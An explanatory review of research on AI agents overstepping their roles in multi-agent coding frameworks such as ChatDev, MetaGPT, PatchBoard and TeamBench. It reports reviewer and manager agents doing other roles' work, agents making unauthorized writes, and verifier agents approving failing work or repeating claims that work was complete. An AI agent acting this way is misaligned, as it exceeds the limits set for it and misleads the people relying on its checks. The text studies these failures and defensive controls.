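The software improved much less than the overstepping rate. Zhou and colleagues report that the "task success rate" rose from 0.6769 to 0.6909 for Qwen and from 0.6174 to 0.6763 for Llama. This rate is the average of three measures from the ChatDev paper (completeness, executability and consistency with the request), not the share of tasks solved. Qian and colleagues had multiplied the three measures instead. For Qwen, the share of programs that ran fell slightly, from 97.1 to 95.6 per cent.

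The quality scores also come from a different benchmark than the overstepping rates quoted alongside them. They come from SRDD, a set of 1,200 software descriptions that Qian and colleagues collected for ChatDev. On SRDD, the marker-based overstepping rate fell by even more, from 81.3 to 15.5 per cent with Qwen and from 62.3 per cent to zero with Llama, while quality rose by 1.4 and 5.9 points respectively.

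### A judge that asks who did the work

Yang and colleagues came closer to measuring overstepping directly. They gave GPT-4o the record of one agent's work on a subtask, along with the instructions for all the roles, and had it classify whether the agent had done another role's work. They instructed it to ignore whether the work was correct, complete or well formatted, and not to rely on single words such as "code" or "test". An agent may discuss or criticise another role's work or suggest changes to it. It oversteps only if it does the work itself, and a single instance is enough.

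This settles a case that the review of `stats.py` left open. A reviewer keeps to its role when it describes a repair, but has probably overstepped if it writes out the repaired file. The paper includes a very similar case from ChatDev, in which the reviewer of a program about cultural facts notes that the code neither provides any facts nor interacts with the user. The reviewer suggests several changes, then writes "Here is an updated version of the code" and spends the rest of its message doing the programmer's job.

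To check the judge, Yang and colleagues labelled a sample of records by hand without seeing its verdicts. Half of the sample were records the judge had marked as overstepping. Their labels matched the judge's on 100 per cent of the CEO's records, 98 per cent of the CPO's and 96 per cent of the reviewer's. This agreement is higher than for the judge of echoing in the Salesforce study. However, the researchers did the check themselves and covered only ChatDev with Qwen, so the figures for MetaGPT depend entirely on the judge.

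At least one agent overstepped its role in 42.67 per cent of ChatDev's runs on the SRDD tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, and in 25.33 per cent of MetaGPT's runs with Llama-3.1-8B. The judge marked 987 records in the ChatDev runs, about two per affected run on average, and 423 in the MetaGPT runs.

The first figure is lower than the 81.3 per cent that Zhou and colleagues found for the same framework, model and tasks. Yang and colleagues observed the reviewer as well as the two officers, so their rate should have been higher if both teams had counted the same thing. Other settings may have differed, but the most likely explanation is that many discussions lacked a proper ending even though no agent had done another's work.

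### The same model in both frameworks

The 42.67 and 25.33 per cent can't show whether MetaGPT's structure helps, because the model changes along with the framework. An appendix to the same paper contains a better comparison. Before choosing which roles to treat, Yang and colleagues ran both frameworks on Qwen2.5-7B and gave both the same 2,000 SWE-Dev tasks. The table shows how often each role overstepped:

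| ChatDev role | Rate | MetaGPT role | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 35.7% | Product Manager | 19.2% |
| CPO | 31.9% | Project Manager | 15.7% |
| Code Reviewer | 18.5% | QA Engineer | 2.1% |
| Programmer | 1.4% | Architect | 0.9% |
| Chief technology officer | 1.2% | Engineer | 0.6% |
| Test Engineer | 0.7% | | |

The appendix doesn't give the share of each framework's runs in which at least one agent overstepped. That share must be at least 35.7 per cent for ChatDev, the rate of its worst role, and can be at most 38.5 per cent for MetaGPT, the sum of the rates for all its roles. If the roles overstepped independently of each other, the shares would be about 65 per cent for ChatDev and 34 per cent for MetaGPT, but the roles probably weren't independent, since one agent's overstepping changes what the next one reads. MetaGPT's agents very likely overstepped less often than ChatDev's. This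 agrees with the MAST counts for CodeLlama-7B, which come from a different labelling model and different tasks.

An agent's task seems to affect how often it oversteps its role more than the format in which it has to deliver the result. All five MetaGPT roles deliver prescribed documents or code, but their rates of overstepping range from 0.6 to 19.2 per cent. The Architect and the Product Manager work under the same kind of format, and one oversteps about 20 times as often as the other. In ChatDev, the programmer hardly ever oversteps, even though the framework relies on conversation.

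In both frameworks, agents that plan or review overstep most, while those that write code or tests mostly keep to their jobs. One possible reason is that a model given a software request tends to start building, which is a programmer's job but not a CEO's. If so, prescribing a requirements document would not prevent overstepping, because its text fields can also hold design decisions or code. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the rates by role don't show what kind of work the managers took over.

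The number of turns differs too. ChatDev's officers talk back and forth, while a MetaGPT manager mainly writes one document. Suppose the CEO sends five messages per task, each with the same independent risk $r$ of overstepping. Then

$$1 - (1-r)^5 = 0.357 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx 0.085$$

A risk of 8.5 per cent per message would be lower than the Product Manager's 19.2 per cent for what may be a single document. This comparison isn't fair either, because a document is longer than a chat message. But it shows how a framework could reduce overstepping just by giving agents fewer turns, even if the format of their output had no effect.

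Finally, the role boundaries differ between the two frameworks. The judge works from each framework's own role instructions, and the duties of ChatDev's CEO and CPO are harder to separate than those of MetaGPT's Architect and Engineer. None of the three teams tested MetaGPT's roles and order of work with agents that write free text, which would help to isolate the effect of the documents.

ChatDev scored higher than MetaGPT on average software quality, even though its agents overstepped their roles more often. On the SRDD tasks, Yang and colleagues measured scores of 0.755 with Qwen and 0.745 with Llama for ChatDev, compared with 0.666 and 0.685 for MetaGPT. A designer who looked only at this measure of task success would therefore choose ChatDev.

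### Examples, second attempts, training and steering

Yang and colleagues compared four ways to reduce overstepping and applied each only to the roles that overstepped often. These were the CEO, CPO and reviewer in ChatDev, and the two managers in MetaGPT.

The simplest method is a few-shot prompt that adds an instruction to stay in role and two examples from other tasks, one of an agent staying in role and one of an agent overstepping. Another method uses GPT-4o to judge every response from these agents. If GPT-4o rejects a response, the agent gets it back with a short explanation of the problem and must write a new one. The fine-tuning follows the LoRA approach of Zhou and colleagues, with 800 records of good role-keeping for each role.

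The last method, their own, changes the model's hidden states while it writes. It needs two things for each role. One is a role vector, which represents what the role instruction does to the model. To obtain it, Yang and colleagues ran the model on many subtasks with and without the instruction, recorded the hidden state of the last token at one layer each time, and averaged the differences:

$$v_r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_n^{\text{with}} - h_n^{\text{without}}\right)$$

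The other is a detector, a linear probe much like the ones that other researchers trained to recognise chat roles. It learned from records that contained overstepping and an equal number that did not. From the current hidden state $h$, it estimates the probability $p$ that the agent is overstepping. At every token, the software then adds some of the role vector:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_r \cdot h + b_r)}}, \qquad \tilde{h} = h + \alpha\, p\, v_r$$

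The constant $\alpha$ sets the maximum strength, which was 1.2 for Qwen and 0.8 for Llama. When the detector detects no overstepping, $p$ is near 0 and the model writes as usual. When $p$ rises, the effect is roughly that of repeating the role instruction inside the model mid-sentence, whereas a role field in a message schema can remind an agent of its role only before it begins to write.

In the cultural facts program, the estimated probability began to rise before the reviewer wrote any code. With steering, the reviewer instead wrote a proper review, saying that the programmer should add a source of facts and a way to select and display them.

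The table gives the results on the SRDD tasks. "Overstepping" is the share of runs with at least one overstepping agent, and quality is the average score described earlier.

| Remedy | ChatDev with Qwen: overstepping | Quality | Seconds per task | MetaGPT with Llama: overstepping | Quality | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.67% | 0.755 | 341 | 25.33% | 0.685 | 499 |
| Few-shot prompt | 25.92% | 0.813 | 294 | 18.75% | 0.724 | 453 |
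| Judge and second attempt | 15.25% | 0.811 | 461 | 15.33% | 0.745 | 531 |
| Fine-tuning | 11.50% | 0.830 | 228 | 19.33% | 0.722 | 361 |
| Steering | 7.75% | 0.838 | 211 | 7.83% | 0.761 | 319 |

The few-shot prompt reduced overstepping a good deal with only two examples and a sentence of instruction. Some of the overstepping in ChatDev probably came just from unclear boundaries between jobs, which designers can correct without changing the model or the message format. The similarity between an agent's work and its role description is again a poor measure of overstepping. In MetaGPT, the prompt cut overstepping by about a quarter, but average similarity only rose from 0.784 to 0.786.

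The second attempts had an unfair advantage, because the same model, using the same criteria, flagged responses during the run and scored the results afterwards. It would have passed every response it had already accepted, unless it judged the same response differently the second time, so most of the remaining overstepping must have occurred in responses that the agents had rewritten. This is a discouraging result for simple retries, because some agents repeated their mistakes in about 15 per cent of runs, even after feedback from a stronger model had identified exactly what they had done wrong. The extra calls also made ChatDev's runs 35 per cent longer.

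Fine-tuning worked well in ChatDev but no better than the few-shot prompt in MetaGPT, and Yang and colleagues don't explain why. Steering reduced overstepping the most in both frameworks and took far fewer resources to prepare than fine-tuning. Its main drawback is that it requires access to the model's hidden states, so a team that runs on a closed model through an ordinary interface can't use it.

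A reviewer's message that contains code looks quite different from one that doesn't, and the probe may have learned little about roles beyond that difference. For the reviewer, a plain search for code blocks might work nearly as well, but the comparison didn't include one.

A variant of steering shows why a low overstepping rate can mislead. When the software added the role vector at full strength all the time, overstepping in ChatDev dropped further, to 5.92 per cent, but quality fell from 0.838 to 0.821, and some agents that had been keeping to their roles began to produce meaningless text. Such text doesn't do another agent's job, so a judge instructed to disregard quality has no grounds for marking it as overstepping.

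### Does overstepping make the software worse?

In ChatDev with Qwen, tasks with overstepping had quality scores 20.75 per cent lower than tasks without it, and took 86 per cent longer. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that overstepping does damage, but it is only a correlation. A difficult request could both make the software worse and lead officers to try to solve it themselves, and long discussions offer more opportunities to overstep.

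A rough calculation tests how far the correlation could explain the effect of the remedies. Let $q$ be the average quality of tasks without overstepping and $s$ the share of tasks with it. If overstepping alone caused the difference, the average quality of all tasks would be

$$Q = q\,(1 - 0.2075\,s)$$

With the unmodified values of 0.755 for $Q$ and 0.4267 for $s$, $q$ is about 0.829. That should be the highest average that any remedy could reach by removing overstepping alone. Steering reached 0.838 with some overstepping left, so it must have improved the software in other ways too, provided that the 20.75 per cent applies to these runs. The few-shot prompt also did better than the formula predicts, with 0.813 instead of 0.784, which may be because an example of good work in a role can teach an agent more than the limits of that role.

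The second attempts provide the best evidence in the three studies that overstepping does some harm to the software, because they changed only the responses the judge had objected to. The formula predicts a gain of 0.047, and the actual gain was 0.056. This isn't conclusive, since a second attempt with comments from GPT-4o might improve any response. A control in which the agents rewrote an equal number of harmless responses would help settle this.

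The same formula fails in the other direction on the results of Zhou and colleagues. A drop from 81.3 to 15.5 per cent should have raised Qwen's quality by about 0.11, but it rose by only 0.014. A small gain would be expected if many of those cases were really badly formatted endings, because correcting the ending of a discussion doesn't improve the program. Zhou and colleagues also trained only the two officers, who never touch the code, whereas Yang and colleagues treated the reviewer too. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned all three roles, using a selection method that didn't rely on the marker alone, ChatDev's quality with Qwen rose by 0.075.

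### Larger and newer models

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were small models even when they came out in 2024. Yang and colleagues justify the choice by citing growing interest in running agents on phones, where larger models don't fit. The rates measured with these two models are weak evidence about the models that companies now use for software agents.

Model size clearly makes some difference. In ChatDev, overstepping fell from 55.9 per cent with the smallest Qwen model tested to 35.8 per cent with the 14-billion-parameter version. Cemri and colleagues found role disobedience in 4 of 100 ChatDev runs with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but this figure can't be compared directly with the other two. The MAST labeller had to look for 14 kinds of failure in an entire trace, and these traces averaged more than 15,000 lines. A judge with one question about one agent's work is likely to notice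 more.

None of these papers gives a rate for current models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) uses the MAST categories to study newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash, as they diagnose faults in computer systems, and it puts disobedience of role specifications at 1.5 per cent. But its percentages for the failure types are identical to those of Cemri and colleagues, so they probably describe the older traces. In the original paper, 1.5 per cent is a share of all the failures found, not of runs. The agents that Jha and colleagues studied also worked alone, so there was no other agent whose work they could take over.

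A new count would not be hard to make. Yang and colleagues print their judge's prompt in full, and both frameworks are open source, so anyone could run the frameworks on a current model and judge the traces with the same prompt.

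## Checking content and limiting what each role may do

A schema cannot prevent a reviewer agent from pasting a finished function into a valid comment. Designers can add further rules for the harness to enforce, but most of these limit what a role may do. Only a judge that reads the text can check what an agent has written.

### Six additions

| Addition | Blocks | Only records | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
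| Sender name set by the harness | Signing as another agent, but no role drift as such | Who wrote a message that flips, echoes or oversteps | Whether the text fits the role |
| Fixed list of next actions | Flipping or overstepping that needs an action off the list | Attempts at other actions, if the harness logs them | All three forms inside the text of an allowed action |
| Table of transitions between roles | Flipping or overstepping that needs another role's turn or decision | Attempts to act out of turn | All three forms inside the text of a proper turn |
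| Tools and write access by role | Overstepping by direct edits | Failed attempts to edit | Echoing, orders, and work dictated in a message |
| Executable tests | No role drift | Faulty work, whoever did it | All three forms, if the code works |
| Judge that reads the text | Any form it recognises before delivery | Any form it recognises in the trace afterwards | Whatever it misjudges |

Because the harness calls each agent, it can fill in the message's sender itself and ignore any name the model writes. If a reviewer writes "my function", the trace still lists the reviewer as the sender, so a checker can compare the sentence with the right role.

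A list of allowed next actions might limit the reviewer to `approve`, `request_changes` or `ask_question`. Without an `assign_task` action, the reviewer can't formally give the programmer a new job, but it can still put one in the text of `request_changes`.

A transition table adds who may act next. For the `average` function, it could be this short:

| Current role | Action | Next role |
|---|---|---|
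| Programmer | submit code | Reviewer |
| Reviewer | request changes | Programmer |
| Reviewer | approve | none, the task ends |

The programmer has no row for approval, so it can't end the task on its own. A similar table would have stopped ChatDev's product officer from closing a discussion without the chief executive. *Introducing Consort* (2026) describes a software team in which a program of this kind sets the order of work. The program replaces the scrum master, the person who keeps a human team to its process. Because it is ordinary code, no argument from an agent can make it skip a step.

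Bai and Cai (2026), in *PatchOptic for Shared-State LLM Workflows with Projected Views and Verified Structured Updates*, tested what gets through without such checks. Models proposed changes to a shared record in 46 cases from finance, medicine, software and other fields. In one case, a model could approve a marketing campaign and schedule its delivery in a single step, before the workflow allowed it. The table shows how many changes in the wrong phase or to the wrong fields the software accepted, on average, in each round of 46 cases:

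| Checks | Mistral 7B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 3.1 |
| Schema only | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Phase and permitted fields | 0 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the design, because the checks define what counts as a violation. The schema row is more informative because it shows that more than half of the violations got past the schema with either model. The experiment measured whether models followed a workflow, which is closer to role-keeping than to task success.

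Limits on tools and write access apply the security principle of least privilege, under which each agent gets only the access its job requires. In an example from *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), an agent with the role "DataReader" can never call a tool that writes or sends data, even if a faulty plan includes that call. The role sets the agent's maximum access, and the designer can narrow it further for each task.

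Executable tests can replace some of a reviewer's opinions with results. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) paired a coder with a tester, with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra taking each role in turn. The tester reruns its collected tests on every new version and sends back written comments with the names of the failing tests. Only the tester can approve the final version. It can run the compiled program but can't see the source code, so it can hardly repair the code line by line. However, it also has the task specification, so it could write a solution in the comments, and that solution would pass the tests if it worked.

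Only a judge checks the text itself for role drift. If it reads each message before delivery, the harness can return one that oversteps the agent's role to the agent that wrote it. This reduced overstepping in ChatDev and MetaGPT but did not eliminate it. A simple search for code could catch some of these messages, but it would also reject a legitimate review that quotes a long faulty passage.

### PatchBoard's changes to a shared record

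*PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these controls. Its agents work on a shared record instead of sending each other messages. Each agent proposes changes as a JSON Patch, a standard list of operations such as adding or replacing a value. A program called the kernel accepts or rejects every proposal.

Before the work starts, a language model called the Architect writes a blueprint that defines the fields of the record, the roles, what each role may read and change, and which events trigger each role. For example, a new unverified claim can cause the kernel to call a verifier. Accepted changes therefore determine when agents get turns, and an agent cannot get one by asking.

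Let $S$ be the current record, $\Delta$ the patch from agent $a$, and $\hat{S}$ the result of applying the patch to a temporary copy. The kernel accepts the patch only if every part of this condition holds:

$$\mathrm{Syntax}(\Delta) \wedge \mathrm{Auth}(\Delta, W_a) \wedge (\hat{S} \neq \bot) \wedge \mathrm{Valid}_{\Sigma}(\hat{S}) \wedge \mathrm{Inv}(S, \Delta, \hat{S})$$

$W_a$ is the set of fields the agent may change, $\bot$ means the patch could not be applied, $\Sigma$ is the schema, and $\mathrm{Inv}$ stands for any further rules in the blueprint.

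In one of the paper's examples, an extractor collects claims and a verifier checks them. The extractor may add claims to the list, but only the verifier may change a claim's status. With invented values, the verifier could send this patch:

```json
[
  {"op": "test", "path": "/claims/3/status", "value": "draft"},
  {"op": "replace", "path": "/claims/3/status", "value": "verified"}
]
```

The kernel confirms that both operations are well-formed and that the verifier has authority over the status field. The `test` operation then checks that the status is still "draft". If it has changed since the verifier read it, the whole patch fails. Here the status is still "draft" and "verified" is an allowed value, so the kernel commits the change. It logs the agent's identity, the event that triggered the call, the patch, and fingerprints of what the agent had read and of the new record.

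Now suppose the extractor sends the same patch to approve its own claim. The syntax, freshness and value are valid, but the extractor has no authority over the status field. The kernel rejects the patch, logs the reason and leaves the record unchanged. A schema check alone would have accepted the patch, because its content is the same whoever sends it.

The agents themselves write the `test` operations used for the freshness check, so an agent that leaves one out could overwrite a newer value in a field it is allowed to change.

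A run printed in the paper shows a different kind of rejection. The task is to put a clean apple on a dining table in a simulated house. The kernel accepts the planner's patch, which names the goal, the object and the destination. Later the actor proposes to put the apple on the table before it has walked there. The actor's role doesn't forbid this, but the verifier, another language model, marks the action as impossible. The log keeps the rejected action, the verifier's hint enters the record as a separate change, and the actor walks to the table first. PatchBoard thus still depends on a model to catch proposals that have the right form and author but the wrong content.

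### Success, ablations and injected faults

Zhang and colleagues tested PatchBoard on 126 household tasks of this kind from the ALFWorld benchmark, with five runs each. All the systems used the same Qwen model and could take at most 20 steps.

| | PatchBoard | Flock | LangGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs solved, out of 630 | 533 | 388 | 194 |
| Success rate | 84.6% | 61.6% | 30.8% |
| Tokens per solved run | 45,500 | 64,200 | 368,300 |

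Multiplying the last two rows gives about 38,500 tokens per attempt for PatchBoard and 39,500 for Flock, so PatchBoard succeeded more often with about the same token use. The results measure task success, and they don't isolate the kernel's effect because the teams also differed in their roles and workflows. In two closer controls, agents had a shared memory without the kernel's checks, in plain form in one and in structured JSON in the other. Both solved fewer tasks than PatchBoard.

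Zhang and colleagues found in their ablations that success fell most when they removed the patch-and-schema interface or the limits on what each agent could read. Removing the interface also more than doubled the tokens used per solved task. They tried limiting each agent's view of the record to 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 characters, and 1,000 worked best. Blueprints written for the task worked better than a fixed schema. These results again measure success and token use.

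The evidence on roles comes from another experiment, which injected 200 faults of each type and counted how many entered the shared record:

| Injected fault | Plain shared memory | Structured JSON memory | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid JSON | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong path or type | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Unauthorized write | 68% | 52% | 0% |
| False claim | 70% | 66% | 43% |

Structured JSON blocked most malformed changes, but it reduced unauthorized writes by only about a quarter and hardly affected false claims. This is some of the clearest evidence that a format and a limit on authority serve different purposes. The experimenters supplied the faults, so the results don't show how often agents try to change each other's fields on their own.

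PatchBoard still accepted 43 per cent of the false claims, because a text field can hold a false sentence. On 240 HotpotQA questions, its answers were about as accurate as those of the other two systems, and Flock made the fewest unsupported claims.

A flawed blueprint can also produce flawed permissions. The kernel checks the blueprint's form, but if the Architect gave a reviewer write access to the code, the kernel would allow it. A designer who wants to keep roles separate would do better to write the permissions by hand.

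### Enforced roles in TeamBench

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, tested role permissions on coding and data tasks. Each agent runs in its own container, an isolated environment where the operating system controls access to files:

| | Planner | Executor | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the full requirements | yes | no | yes |
| Changes the code | no | yes | no |
| Gives the final verdict | no | no | yes |
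| Writes messages to the others | yes | yes | yes |

In one experiment, they compared these teams with teams whose roles existed only in the prompts. They used 25 tasks, models from three providers and two variants of each task, and counted role violations in the traces:

| Event | Roles in prompts only | Enforced roles |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier tries to edit code | 256 | 72 |
| Executor does the planning | 261 | 416 |
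| Total | 517 | 488 |

The Verifier's attempts to change the code fell by 72 per cent, and permissions blocked the rest. But the Executor did much more of the planning, so total drift hardly changed. Drift seems to have changed form more than it declined. Pass rates did not differ significantly between the teams, so measuring only task success would have missed this shift.

The teams with roles only in prompts shared their tools and conversation history, so the other teams' separate histories may have caused part of the change in these counts. A third condition with enforced roles and a shared history could have settled this, but its results were inconclusive. The Executor could not read the full requirements, so some of its planning may have been necessary.

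TeamBench also shows how unreliable a model can be as a judge. When Verifiers gave a verdict on work that failed the benchmark's tests, they approved it 49.4 per cent of the time, with rates from 36 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77 per cent for Gemini-3 Flash. Some Verifiers never looked at the evidence, and others repeated the Executor's statement that the work was complete. Judging software is harder, though, than spotting a finished function in a review, and the judge of overstepping in ChatDev agreed with human labels far more often.

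### Errors in successful runs

Pass rates can also hide other kinds of errors. For example, completed negotiations between buyers and sellers often contained echoing. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) looked for such errors more broadly in 1,828 traces from nine system-benchmark combinations. It defines an implicit failure as a concrete error that occurs at some step but does not by itself decide the run's outcome.

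Gemini 3.1 Pro read each trace and marked these errors. It found at least one in 140 of 258 successful runs (54.3 per cent) and in 1,181 of 1,570 failed runs (75.2 per cent). The two rates are hard to compare because the successful and failed runs came from different mixes of systems. One web-browsing system produced 39 per cent of the failed runs, and a coding system produced another 223 and no successful ones.

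The figure for successful runs is more useful here, and the checks on the judge support it reasonably well. Two people reviewed 73 of the judge's annotations. Both accepted 64, and there were none that both rejected. They also found 21 errors that the judge had missed, but only 5 of these were found by both reviewers. In a comparison of four judge models on 90 traces, at least two other models confirmed 69 per cent of the errors that Gemini had marked. Many of the disagreements were about whether to count a repeated mistake once or several times.

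None of the eight error categories is specifically about roles. The closest is "misunderstanding", which covers agents that misunderstand their task, role, constraints or setting. It accounts for 2.8 per cent of the 3,044 errors, or about 85, and an unknown share of those concern roles. Failed tool use and wrong actions together account for almost half of all errors. MASIF shows that success hides many mistakes, but it gives no rate for hidden role drift.

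A second set of labels describes what happened after each error, and these can make role drift look like a benefit. In one MetaGPT run, the tester writes tests that would crash, and the reviewer notices and supplies a corrected version, which Huang and colleagues call "peer repair". Under the rule that Yang and colleagues gave their judge, however, a reviewer that rewrites the tests has probably overstepped its role. Peer repair is rare and followed only 42 of the 3,044 errors.

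The researchers also tested whether these errors matter by replacing the faulty step with a corrected one and letting the run continue. In failed MetaGPT runs on multiple-choice questions, this produced the right answer 47.2 per cent of the time, compared with 1.0 per cent when the faulty step was left in place. For ChatDev, the figures were 35.8 and 8.0 per cent. The correction did not help in a research system. These are gains in task success, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, so it may sometimes have supplied the answer itself. The gains are also hard to reconcile with the definition, because if correcting an error rescues nearly half of the failed runs, the error seems to have decided many of them.

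### Action and influence

Permissions limit the changes an agent can make itself, but not the changes it can cause others to make. A reviewer without write access can't commit code, but it can dictate a function for the programmer to commit, as with `stats.py`, and every permission check passes.

TeamBench probably shows that an agent can affect work it has no permission to edit. On 155 tasks with Gemini-3 Flash, removing the Verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. Kim and colleagues attribute some of the damage to Verifiers editing work that was already nearly right. But the Verifier in these teams could only read the code, so if the permissions worked, any such damage must have come through its messages.

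No designer would want to remove influence altogether, because a review that can't change the code is useless. The difficulty is to let the reviewer's criticism through without its code. A checker could at least measure how much the reviewer dictated. If $L_{\text{code}}$ is the set of new lines that the programmer commits and $L_{\text{comment}}$ the set of lines in the reviewer's last comment, the dictated share is

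$$d = \frac{|L_{\text{code}} \cap L_{\text{comment}}|}{|L_{\text{code}}|}$$

If the programmer copies a whole module from the comment, $d$ is 1. If it writes its own repair from a description of the fault, $d$ is close to 0. Renaming a few variables in copied code would also lower $d$, even though the programmer would still be copying.

Bai and Cai found the same limit in their software. They submitted nine patches that copied a value from a field the agent was not allowed to read. Their full set of checks rejected all nine, whereas checks on phase and write access alone let eight through. However, if an agent has already seen a hidden value and types it out, the patch contains no reference to the source field, so it passes the check. Similarly, a programmer that retypes the reviewer's function leaves no evidence of where the code came from.

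It can be reasonable to let a reviewer dictate some code, because replacement code is exact and may save another round with the programmer. Handoffs also lose information. In TeamBench, the Planner's messages contained 79 per cent of the critical terms from the requirements, but only 24 per cent appeared in the Executor's tool calls and their output, though the Executor may have used some of the rest without repeating the words. A strict ban on code in reviews could turn a precise correction into a vague one that the programmer misunderstands. For a small script with good tests, the user may reasonably prefer the quicker repair.

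The argument against this is that the reviewer then judges its own code, and *Introducing Consort* argues that an agent in this position has every incentive to grade generously. TeamBench's Verifiers approved nearly half of the failing work they judged even when another agent had written it, so weakening the check further would be risky. Tests reduce this risk only for behavior that someone has thought to test. If the reviewer decides that an empty list should return `None` and also writes the test for it, the function will pass even if the user wanted an error.

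A compromise is to let the reviewer supply code but not approve it. When the dictated share is high, the harness could send the next version to a second reviewer that has not seen the first reviewer's comment. This keeps the help and restores a separate check, but requires another model call. The second reviewer would often run on the same model as the first, though, and might overlook the same fault.
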